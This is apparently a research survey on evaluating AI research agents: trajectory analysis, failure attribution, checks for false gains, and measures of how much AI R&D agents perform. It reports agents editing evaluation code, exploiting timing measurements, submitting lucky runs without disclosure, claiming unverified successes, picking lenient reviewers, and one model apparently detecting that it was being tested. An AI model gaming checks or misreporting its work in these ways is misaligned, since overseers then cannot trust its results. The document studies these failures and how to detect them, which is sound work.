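To tell these causes apart, a team needs each agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, tool calls and outputs on a task. Anthropic learned this when users complained that Claude Research missed obvious information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the product's lead agent plans a search and creates several other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. Several agents contribute to the final answer, and they can take different routes even when the prompt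 is identical, so repeating a failed request may not reproduce the failure.

A bad query, a poor source and a failing tool can all leave the same fact out of the final answer, but each needs a different fix. With the full record, the developers could fix the causes systematically. They also monitored patterns in the agents' decisions, without reading individual conversations, so as to protect users' privacy.

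Records are only useful if someone knows what to look for. People testing an early version noticed that the agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs. The automatic tests had missed this. The developers added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped correct the problem.

### Reading thousands of trajectories

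*Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so nobody can read every transcript from a large evaluation. Dubois and colleagues describe how to have a language model do most of the reading. In their example, a model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security tasks, each of which it attempted ten times.

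People begin by reading a sample of the agent's attempts. It should include successes and failures, long and short attempts, tasks whose results vary between attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Cybench reports that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways, so the researchers then defined four categories: no refusal; a partial refusal followed by real progress; an indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so; and a complete refusal. When the causes are less clear, a model can propose the categories from the sample. An "other" category helps to reveal unexpected kinds of failure.

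Next, a language model labels every trajectory. Dubois and colleagues advise having it give its reasons before the label and cite the relevant passage, because models sometimes report things that are not in the text.

People then label some of the trajectories themselves, ideally without seeing the model's labels. They need to include trajectories in which the model found nothing, so that they can discover what it misses. In the Cybench example, the model chose the correct category out of four for 99.0 percent of 400 trajectories. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, though, and people and the model would probably disagree more about less obvious failures. The researchers also used these results to improve the definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the new definition on the same trajectories, although a fresh sample would have been a fairer test.

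The human labels also make it possible to correct the totals. Let q be the share of trajectories that the model flags, r the share of real cases that it catches, and f the share of all other trajectories that it flags by mistake. The true share of cases is then

x = (q − f) / (r − f).

If the model flags 12 percent of trajectories, catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, then real cases make up about 9.3 percent of trajectories. A team that counted flags would overstate the problem, since only 62 percent of the flagged trajectories are real cases and the 20 percent of real cases that the model misses don't fully offset the false flags.

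Docent now supports this whole procedure. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that a coding agent analysing trajectories can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that none of this is visible in its final report. So Docent has the agent write a plan that a person can review before it runs. Some steps of the plan select and group trajectories with database queries. In others, a language model reads each trajectory, judges it and cites supporting passages.

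To find common failures, Docent first has a model judge each trajectory separately, then groups the results by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, it can keep dividing these groups until each describes a problem specific enough for a developer to fix. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Docent's summaries often contained false positives. Its citations make such errors easier to spot, but people still have to check the citations.

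### Changing the suspected cause

A failure label can be frequent without explaining why the failures happen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trajectory cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it, and that telling them apart requires changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

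Meng and colleagues investigated a refusal in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents assist with harmful requests. Claude had refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message showed a file path containing the words "benchmark" and "harmful_tools". When the researchers removed these words from the message and let Claude continue from that point, it no longer refused. Claude had apparently inferred from the path that it was being tested, so the refusal was weak evidence of how it would behave with a real user.

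One successful rerun after a change can still be luck. If an agent normally solves a task in three of ten attempts, about 30 percent of its failed attempts would succeed if rerun with no change. The team therefore needs several reruns with the change and several without it.

The rerun also has to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued the run from each, with a fixed program in place of an agent. Copies restored from the same save always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saves had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original. The final scores had matched even before the fix, so comparing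 scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

When several agents share a task, a developer also wants to know which one made the mistake. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the attempt succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when a second agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* while comparing the rankings, but the wrong answer, five films instead of six, did not appear until step 19.

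Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the step that best explains the failure. They tested it on Who&When, a collection of 184 human-labeled failures, and on 300 text examples from the newer Who&When Pro, whose developers made each failure by replaying a successful attempt up to some point and then inserting an error. The table compares DeFA with a single reading of the whole record, both using GLM-5.2.

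| Collection and method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, single reading | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, single reading | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The figures on Who&When Pro are probably higher because its developers built each case with one known error in an otherwise successful attempt. Failures in daily work are likely to be more like those in the older collection, where DeFA is much better than a single reading at naming the exact step but hardly better at getting within three steps of it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, a single reading was slightly better at getting within three steps. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA. On Who&When Pro, DeFA also named the right type of error in only 41 percent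 of cases.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about the right answer. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of those 14, the agents had tried several plans that each failed for a different reason. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. People also seem to disagree more as tasks get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement between three people was 0.91 for customer-service tasks of about 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks of about 120 steps, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

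Ma and colleagues test each suspected error instead of relying on the labels. Their system, DoVer, splits a failed attempt into its separate plans and proposes an error in each. It then edits the plan or the instruction at that point and reruns the agents from there. This turned 18 percent of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another. It also confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the proposed explanations, leaving the rest undecided even after a rerun. A repair that works repeatedly is more useful to a developer than a diagnosis that matches a doubtful label.

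### OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers already use agents for much of this analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to help train and release later ones.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. It helped them track patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions with users, and proposed fixes. It also built applications that let researchers see exactly how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'.

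For the release, engineers used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. When some users ran into strange problems, Codex helped find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's context. It also helped explain why the system could so rarely reuse stored results of earlier computation. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of GPUs as demand surged and helped keep response times stable.

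During a trial with early users, one researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex completed each time it responded. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users reacted positively or negatively, and how much progress it made. It applied the rules to all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it made more progress with fewer questions. Many of the trial's results were counter-intuitive, so a data scientist worked with the model to build new data pipelines and charts. Codex then summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

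Speed is the least doubtful part of this account. The model was judging its own performance, and OpenAI does not mention a comparison with human labels. In the Cybench example, similar text-matching rules were too crude to count refusals, and user satisfaction is probably harder to recognise than a refusal. OpenAI also gives no figures for the faults Codex missed or the working time it saved.

Some headlines about the announcement claimed that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls that an overstatement and points out that OpenAI never made the claim. The tasks, such as managing releases, debugging and handling test results, resemble those that some other software companies already give to agents. The article is right about the headlines, because OpenAI describes people using an agent for many separate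 jobs, and nothing in its account suggests that the model decided what to train or when the result was good enough to release.

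## Deciding whether a reported improvement is real

An agent usually ends an experiment with a verdict, such as "this change lowered the loss", and its next experiment often builds on it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' verdicts with the results in their logs. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16 percent on the NanoGPT speedrun and 29 percent on a set of chip-design tasks had beaten the run's best result so far. The speedrun agents based 194 of 324 follow-up experiments on gains that were not real.

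The speedrun agents mostly mistook noise for progress, since running the same program twice changed the loss by more than most of their changes did. In the chip-design tasks, an agent calling a result an improvement was no evidence that it was one. Of the experiments that agents gave no verdict on, 31 percent beat the best result, a slightly higher share than among those they called improvements.

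Some agents are more careful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects and reports that reviewers who read all the code and every model call found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Seven of 11 respondents had expected the agents to pick favourable results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport results, but they show that a false gain needn't involve deception, so a team needs checks that catch false gains whatever the cause.

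### Seven causes and their checks

| Cause | Sign | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gain is no larger than the usual spread between seeds | Rerun both versions with fresh seeds |
| Selection among many trials | The result is the best of a long search, and the report leaves out the rest | Count the trials in the ledger, then retest only the winner on fresh seeds and held-out data |
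| Test data in the training data | The score is implausibly high, or falls sharply on new questions | Search the training data for test items and retest on questions written later |
| A changed metric | The report uses another metric, or fewer questions, than the plan | Recompute the planned metric on the full test for both versions |
| An unfair baseline | The baseline had less tuning or computing, or its score comes from an old report | Rerun the baseline with the same code, budget and tuning effort |
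| A shortcut that satisfies the scorer | The score rises but related measures don't, or the change affects how scoring works | Score the model with a clean copy of the evaluation, then remove the suspicious part and rerun |
| Checks that never ran | No job in the scheduler's records matches the claim | Match each claim to a logged job and repeat one of them |

A small test can produce a false gain by chance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was training a model to follow instructions. The untrained model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts, and a trained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 0.07, so a gain of 0.05 is weak evidence of improvement. The gain disappeared when the agent switched to the full test, which has a standard error of about 0.02, and the agent correctly concluded that its training recipe was at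 fault.

An unfair baseline can make an ineffective method look useful. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a comparison on tabular data in which a language model advised a conventional search program on what to try next. When the search without advice had the same budget and started from the same default settings, the advice produced no measurable improvement on held-out data.

A change of metric is harder to judge because several choices can be reasonable. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents analysed employment data, and the researchers repeated each final analysis with other common measures, such as full-time employees instead of total headcount. The agents chose measures partly by which results were statistically significant and partly by what seemed sensible, and the balance varied with the model and context. A team can check a training experiment the same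 way, by repeating the evaluation with other metrics. If a training change improves only one of several reasonable metrics, it probably isn't worth adopting.

A reported improvement is easiest to judge when the report cites checks that never ran. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had passed verification. The agent's instructions alone didn't prevent the false claims, which stopped only when the researchers built verification into the harness.

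### The best of 100 useless changes

Selection deserves a calculation because it can create a convincing gain without any mistake in a single trial. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect. The baseline's true score is known, and the score of a single run varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, the probability that all 100 apparent gains stay below x points is

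Φ(x / 0.3)^100.

This equals one half when Φ(x / 0.3) is about 0.993, which means that x is 2.46 standard deviations, or 0.74 points. The average of the best result is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations. So the best of the 100 useless changes will appear to gain about

2.51 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75 points.

A useless change has only a 2 percent chance of appearing to gain more than 0.6 points, but the chance that at least one of 100 useless changes does so is 90 percent. The largest apparent gain grows slowly with the number of useless changes tried, from 0.46 points for the best of 10 to 0.97 for the best of 1,000.

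Rerunning the change with fresh seeds removes the illusory gain because the luck that made the change win doesn't affect the new runs. Suppose the team runs the winner and the baseline nine times each. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/9), or 0.14 points. If the change does nothing, the difference will be within 0.28 points of zero 95 percent of the time, so a useless change is very unlikely to show a gain of 0.75 again. The 18 extra runs increase the compute used by the search by 18 percent. If the team retests five finalists instead of one, the chance that a useless one passes rises from 2.5 to as much as 12 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.36 points brings that chance back down.

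Fresh seeds don't remove all the luck. A change can also win because it happens to suit the particular questions in the validation set, and that advantage returns in every rerun on the same questions. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.3 combines 0.24 from the seeds and 0.18 from the questions. The questions then account for 0.18² / 0.3², or 36 percent, of the variance, and about 0.27 of the 0.75 points would remain however many seeds the team used. Only new, held-out questions remove that part, and if the agent sees the score on them during the search, they become a second validation set.

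In a real search, some changes do have effects, but selection still exaggerates them. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of 100 changes will appear to gain about 0.79 points, of which only about 0.08 are real. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, agents found two designs for a network that solves a physical equation, and the researchers trained each design ten more times. Both reduced one kind of error to less than a hundredth of the baseline's, so the gains were real. But the design that the agents had picked for its low score on that error did worse than its original result in all ten runs. The other, picked for a different reason, repeated its original result fairly closely.

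Choosing the best scorer also favours candidates that the test scores too highly. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs that find patterns in DNA and tested them on 15 artificial cases. The scores agreed well with those on a full benchmark of 53 cases for most programs, but not for those near the top. In one group, the program that scored best on the small test gave pathological results on the full benchmark. A team should therefore check the top scorer most closely, even if the test works well for ordinary candidates.

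Agents sometimes knowingly report lucky results. In an experiment by Epoch AI, agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of the selection.

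### A real record with exploits mixed in

A single submission can contain both a real advance and a false one. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU. A 2026 study gave three models five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Fable 5 got the best result, cutting the training time by 7.6 percent, from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds. It did this mainly by starting with smaller images, a method common elsewhere but new to this contest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record program.

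During the attempts, the scoring program had recorded an improvement of 22.0 percent for Fable 5. Much of the difference came from changes that reduced the measured time without making training more efficient. Some moved work outside the timed part of the program, and others exploited differences between machines. The two percentages come from slightly different timing programs, so the exact size of the false improvement is uncertain. All three models tried to influence the measurement, but Fable 5 did so more often and more inventively.

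Fable 5 may not have regarded this as cheating. It reserved the word "genuine" for real speedups, but also listed one of the exploits among its main techniques. It often turned to exploits after it had declared the work complete and the harness had automatically prompted it to keep improving. Letting the agent stop when it reports having no further legitimate ideas would at least remove that pressure.

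Reading the model's own account wouldn't have revealed the problem. One final report credited the model with parts of the program that it had received at the start. The report also measured progress from a baseline of about 12 seconds, when the actual starting point was about 2.2 seconds. The researchers settled the question by reading the changes, counting the setup time, keeping the type of machine constant and running the best solution 200 times.

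### Controlled tests of automated research systems

To measure how often a system makes such errors, researchers need tasks with a known right answer. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have memorised from the internet. In it, a program must accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

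| Fault | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick 4 of 20 datasets, seeing the best known score for each but not its difficulty | Took the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs | Took 47.1% from the easiest of five levels, against 18.0% when it saw no scores |
| Using test data in training | 20 or 30% of the test labels are wrong, so an honest score can't be much above 80 or 70% | No use of test data, but undisclosed changes to the dataset in 2 of 20 runs | No use of test data, but changes to the dataset in 5 of 20 runs, with scores up to 100% |
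| Reporting only the flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, one of which looks worse because of wrong labels | Choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions | Often replaced both with metrics of its own |
| Selecting by test score | Choose among five finished experiments after the researchers reverse their test scores | Picked the one with the best training and validation scores 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5% | Picked it 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0% |

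The last test gives the clearest result because the researchers changed only the test scores. After they reversed the scores, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49 percent of the time, up from zero. Both systems are old, but the error comes from the harness, which shows test scores to the component that chooses the winner, so a newer model in the same harness could make it too. The other results look more like carelessness than an attempt to make the results look better, though a score of 100 percent on a substitute dataset misleads readers just as much either way.

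Luo and colleagues then asked whether a language model could detect these faults. For each of the four, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had to plant some faults by hand, including leaked test data. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51.4 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74.0 percent overall, and from 45.5 to 80.0 percent for leaked test data.

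Even with the logs, the detector caught 78.3 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 30.0 percent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22 percent of the flags would be correct. The detector could help a team decide what to examine first, but a flag alone should not be grounds for rejecting a result.

A newer detector from Shi and colleagues does better on clear cases of cheating. A language model quotes statements and actions from an agent's log, a program confirms that each quotation appears there, and only actions that the agent carried out count as evidence. The researchers applied the detector to 91 runs in which agents trained small language models. Independent auditors had ruled on 90 of the runs and found that in 11 of them the agent trained on test items or used a forbidden model. The detector flagged 10 of these 11 and missed the other because the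 relevant script never entered the log.

The detector flagged 23 runs in all, more than twice as many as the auditors. Some of the extra flags are probably justified, because the detector also checks for lucky seeds and scores from partial tests, which the auditors' ruling didn't cover. The opportunity to exploit a test seems to matter a great deal, since the detector flagged 10 of 14 runs on one test and none of 15 on another. A team that finds one exploit should therefore check every other run on the same task.

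### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number in an agent's report may be genuine but belong to another experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine agents had written about open scientific problems. Only 21 of the papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check. The researchers traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

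Searching the result files for a number is a poor test, because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, and tests whether nearby false values would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it could certify only about a quarter of all numbers, and people traced most of the rest. A person should review any number that fails the automatic check, because failing doesn't show that the number is wrong.

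Attaching a result to the wrong experiment is an easier mistake to prevent than to detect. If a script copies each value from the result file into the report along with the run's identifier, the agent cannot attach the value to the wrong experiment.

The verdict on a whole report also depends on which AI judge is used. When the researchers had a different model in a different harness re-examine 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as the original judge had. A pass rate from a single AI judge is therefore hard to interpret unless people have checked some of its decisions.

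### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies leaves some of the seven causes untouched.

| Remedy | Works best against | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluation code | Changes to the metric or the scoring | Luck, selection, unfair baselines | Slightly to moderately longer runs |
| Independent rerun | Chance, selection, invented results | Leaked test data, unless the questions are new | Several runs of both versions |
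| Review by another model | Undisclosed choices, claims without a matching job | A substantial share of subtle errors | Many model calls and false alarms |
| Human review | Unclear rules, unfair comparisons | Details in very long logs | Expert time |

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested locks on three machine learning tasks. Agents with ordinary instructions to improve a score edited the evaluation code in half of the runs, and the reported score no longer matched the true one. These edits had no effect when the researchers scored the models with a clean copy of the code outside the agent's workspace. Runs with the locks took about 25 to 31 percent longer, but only 2 percent longer when the agent changed nothing. The study used two small open models and only two kinds of agent, so the rate of one half is weak evidence of how often current systems make such edits.

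In the same study, scripted attacks on an unprotected system always succeeded. Protecting only the evaluation code or only the test data left the other exposed, but protecting both stopped every attack. The separate control program in Wong's system offers similar protection for the decision to keep a change. However, none of these protections helps determine whether a better score is due to luck or a real improvement.

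Even rare exploits can change a conclusion. *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes that METR found exploits in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks when it tested OpenAI's o3. If METR had counted those attempts as successes, the model would have scored well above human experts. When reviewers have limited time, it makes sense for them to read the highest-scoring attempts first.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review by a second model on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the documents found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different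 one. The weakest outside reviewer did no better than the original model. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40 percent of the errors, and the study did not test whether reviewers could find errors in experiments.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which auditing agents receive 50 claims from a research agent, along with its code and records, and have to find the claims that the researchers have corrupted. A team can test its own reviewer in the same way by planting a few known errors each month and checking which ones the reviewer misses.

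An agent shouldn't be able to choose which review of its work counts. The trade publication R&D World describes research agents that consulted several AI review tools. The agents gave the most weight to the most lenient tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

### When a second agent does not help

Adding agents can make checking worse if each is responsible for only one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements,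 so the researchers measured how much safety the single agent and the team each gave up.

A more capable model doesn't guarantee a more careful team. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most about 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

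Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When they did see a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The researchers estimated that a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after they accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to repair it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task.

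Reviews did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers tried reviews by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager. They also explicitly told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

In the most reliable arrangement, one programmer, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification and gave it to everyone. On the sepsis task, a safety lead alone raised the score by 26 points over the ordinary team, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The specification seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it hardly affected how often they tested the program.

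The study tested only versions of Claude, and the tests concerned safety goals rather than false gains, but an experiment can fail in the same way. One agent may prepare the data, another train the model and a third evaluate it, each doing its part correctly, while nobody checks whether the training data contain the test questions. A reviewing agent is most likely to help if it checks complete claims, like the reviewers in Du and colleagues' system, and has the authority to rerun or reject the result.

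### An acceptance checklist

A team can apply these checks before adding a change to the baseline. The checks that take the fewest resources come first, so that the team can rule out most false gains before doing any reruns.

1. **Plan.** The reported gain uses the metric, test set and threshold that the team wrote down before the search.
2. **Trials.** The ledger contains every trial, including failures, and the report states how many trials the agent searched to find this result.
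3. **Numbers.** Every figure in the report carries the identifier of the run that produced it, and a script copied it from the result file.
4. **Scoring.** A clean copy of the evaluation, which the agent cannot edit, gives the same score.
5. **Data.** A search finds no test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data.
6. **Baseline.** The baseline ran on the same type of machine, with the same code and budget and comparable tuning.
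7. **Mechanism.** A reviewer with the full logs and code can explain the gain, and finds no part of it that comes only from how the test measures or times the result.
8. **Fresh seeds.** Someone other than the agent that proposed the change reruns both versions. The gain exceeds the threshold, which the team has raised if it is retesting several finalists.
9. **Held-out data.** The gain also appears on questions that played no part in the search. The team uses these once and reports the size of the gain from this test, not from the search.
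10. **Decision.** One named person or agent is responsible for the complete claim and marks it as accepted, rejected or unconfirmed. An unconfirmed change stays out of the baseline until someone has settled the open point.

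## How much of the work agents do today

People still carry out or approve many of the steps described so far, even at companies whose agents run most experiments. Several developers have published figures for how much of the work agents do. The figures range from about a quarter to more than 90 percent, largely because the companies count different things.

In March 2026 MiniMax announced that its model M2.7 could handle 30 to 50 percent of its reinforcement learning team's workflow. The company listed twelve activities for the agent, from reviewing literature to adjusting settings during a run, and left critical decisions and discussions to researchers.

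MiniMax doesn't define the unit or say how it arrived at the figure. It can't have just counted the activities on its list, because that would give 12 of 14, or 86 percent. Perhaps the agent does only part of each activity, or the company means working time. The range might reflect differences between projects, or MiniMax might be unsure. The company writes that the model "is capable of handling" this share, which could be more than the team usually gives it.

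### The same week in five units

Suppose a project has ten steps that used to take a team 40 hours, and agents now do five of them. If those five took 8 hours, agents do 50 percent of the steps but only 20 percent of the hours. Both figures come from the same formula,

share = Σ w(i) a(i) / Σ w(i).

Here a(i) is the fraction of step i that agents do, from 0 to 1, and w(i) is the weight of that step. With equal weights, the result is the share of steps that agents do. If w(i) is the number of hours step i used to take, the result is the share of those hours.

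Suppose also that people in this invented team spend 2 hours writing instructions and checking the agents' work, so their own time falls from 40 to 34 hours. The agents also run extra tests that nobody did before and that would have taken a person 60 hours. The agents cost $1,700, and an hour of a person's time costs $100.

| What the team counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5 of 10 | 50% |
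| Hours the steps used to take | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Working time that people save | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| All work, including the new tests, in human hours | 68 of 102 | 67% |
| Spending | $1,700 of $5,100 | 33% |

A manager deciding how many people the project needs should use the 15 percent figure, but the 67 percent figure is more relevant to someone supervising the agents, because new work can go wrong too.

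When agents' work is measured in human hours, projects that people wouldn't otherwise have done can easily dominate the total. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, which is equivalent to a month's work by 48 people. Without Claude, the company probably wouldn't have done the project at all.

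A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does, and so changes the total as well as the agents' share. This is a fair objection, but a fixed list of tasks avoids some of the problem. A company can rate the same tasks every few months to see how the agents' share changes, as long as it updates the list when jobs change.

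*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. Changes in researchers' time are the better guide to what agents have taken over, because spending can also rise when agents use a lot of computing on work of little value. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers have computing bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. If such a researcher costs $2,000 a day, agents account for 92 percent of the combined cost, but not necessarily 92 percent of the work.

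### Code, sessions and reviews

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines that enter its production code and that it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also estimated the share at 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate.

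Lines of code are still a poor measure of work. The figure leaves out the time engineers spend directing Claude and reviewing what it writes. The share also rises when an agent uses more lines for the same job or takes on extra jobs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and a fifth of that would be 1.6 times the entire 2024 amount. The part not written by Claude is somewhat smaller than a fifth, and some of it wasn't typed by a person, so engineers aren't necessarily writing more code by hand than before. But agents clearly haven't just replaced 80 percent of the code that engineers used to write.

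Anthropic's 76 percent success rate for the most open-ended coding sessions is the share of those sessions in which a Claude model judged that the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. Calculating the share of work that agents do also requires knowing how much people delegate. At that success rate, if engineers gave Claude 40 percent of their open-ended problems, it would solve about 30 percent of all their open-ended problems without corrections. The rate also depends on which problems engineers delegate, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings.

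Anthropic's figure for automated code review is narrower still. Automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past existing checks, so they were probably harder to find than most, and catching a third of them is a good result. But Anthropic still has people review code, and it describes their reviews as a new bottleneck.

### Anthropic's figures by degree of autonomy

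A company can also rate each kind of work by how independently AI does it. Anthropic has begun to do this with a scale based on Epoch AI's. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the rating as one of three measurements, alongside the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports the main results in 杨's article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

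In August 2026, about 26 percent of the work that Anthropic measured was at the level "AI leads" or higher, up from less than 1 percent in February. At "AI leads", the AI does most of the work under supervision. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at "AI collaborates" or higher, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it.

These are the most informative figures from any developer because they distinguish working with an agent from handing a task over to it. At least 64 percent of the work counted toward the 90 percent figure but had not reached "AI leads". People probably still directed Claude closely in that work, so the 90 percent figure does not mean that agents do over 90 percent of Anthropic's research.

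The 26 percent also depends on how the company weights its tasks. If one of four tasks takes up half of everyone's time, moving it to "AI leads" adds 25 percentage points when tasks are weighted equally and 50 when they are weighted by hours. It is also unclear what total the 26 percent refers to, because 杨 describes it once as a share of all internal AI research and development and once as a share of the work in which Claude takes part. The two would be close if Claude takes part in nearly everything, as the 90 percent figure suggests.

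The rapid rise since February has led people to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Such dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose the February share was exactly 1 percent. A straight line through the February and August values reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 90 percent near the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the same two values is equally reasonable, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. In the standard version, ln(p / (1 − p)) rises at a constant rate, where p is the share. It rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, which puts 50 percent in October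 2026 and 90 percent around February 2027, about ten months earlier than the straight line does.

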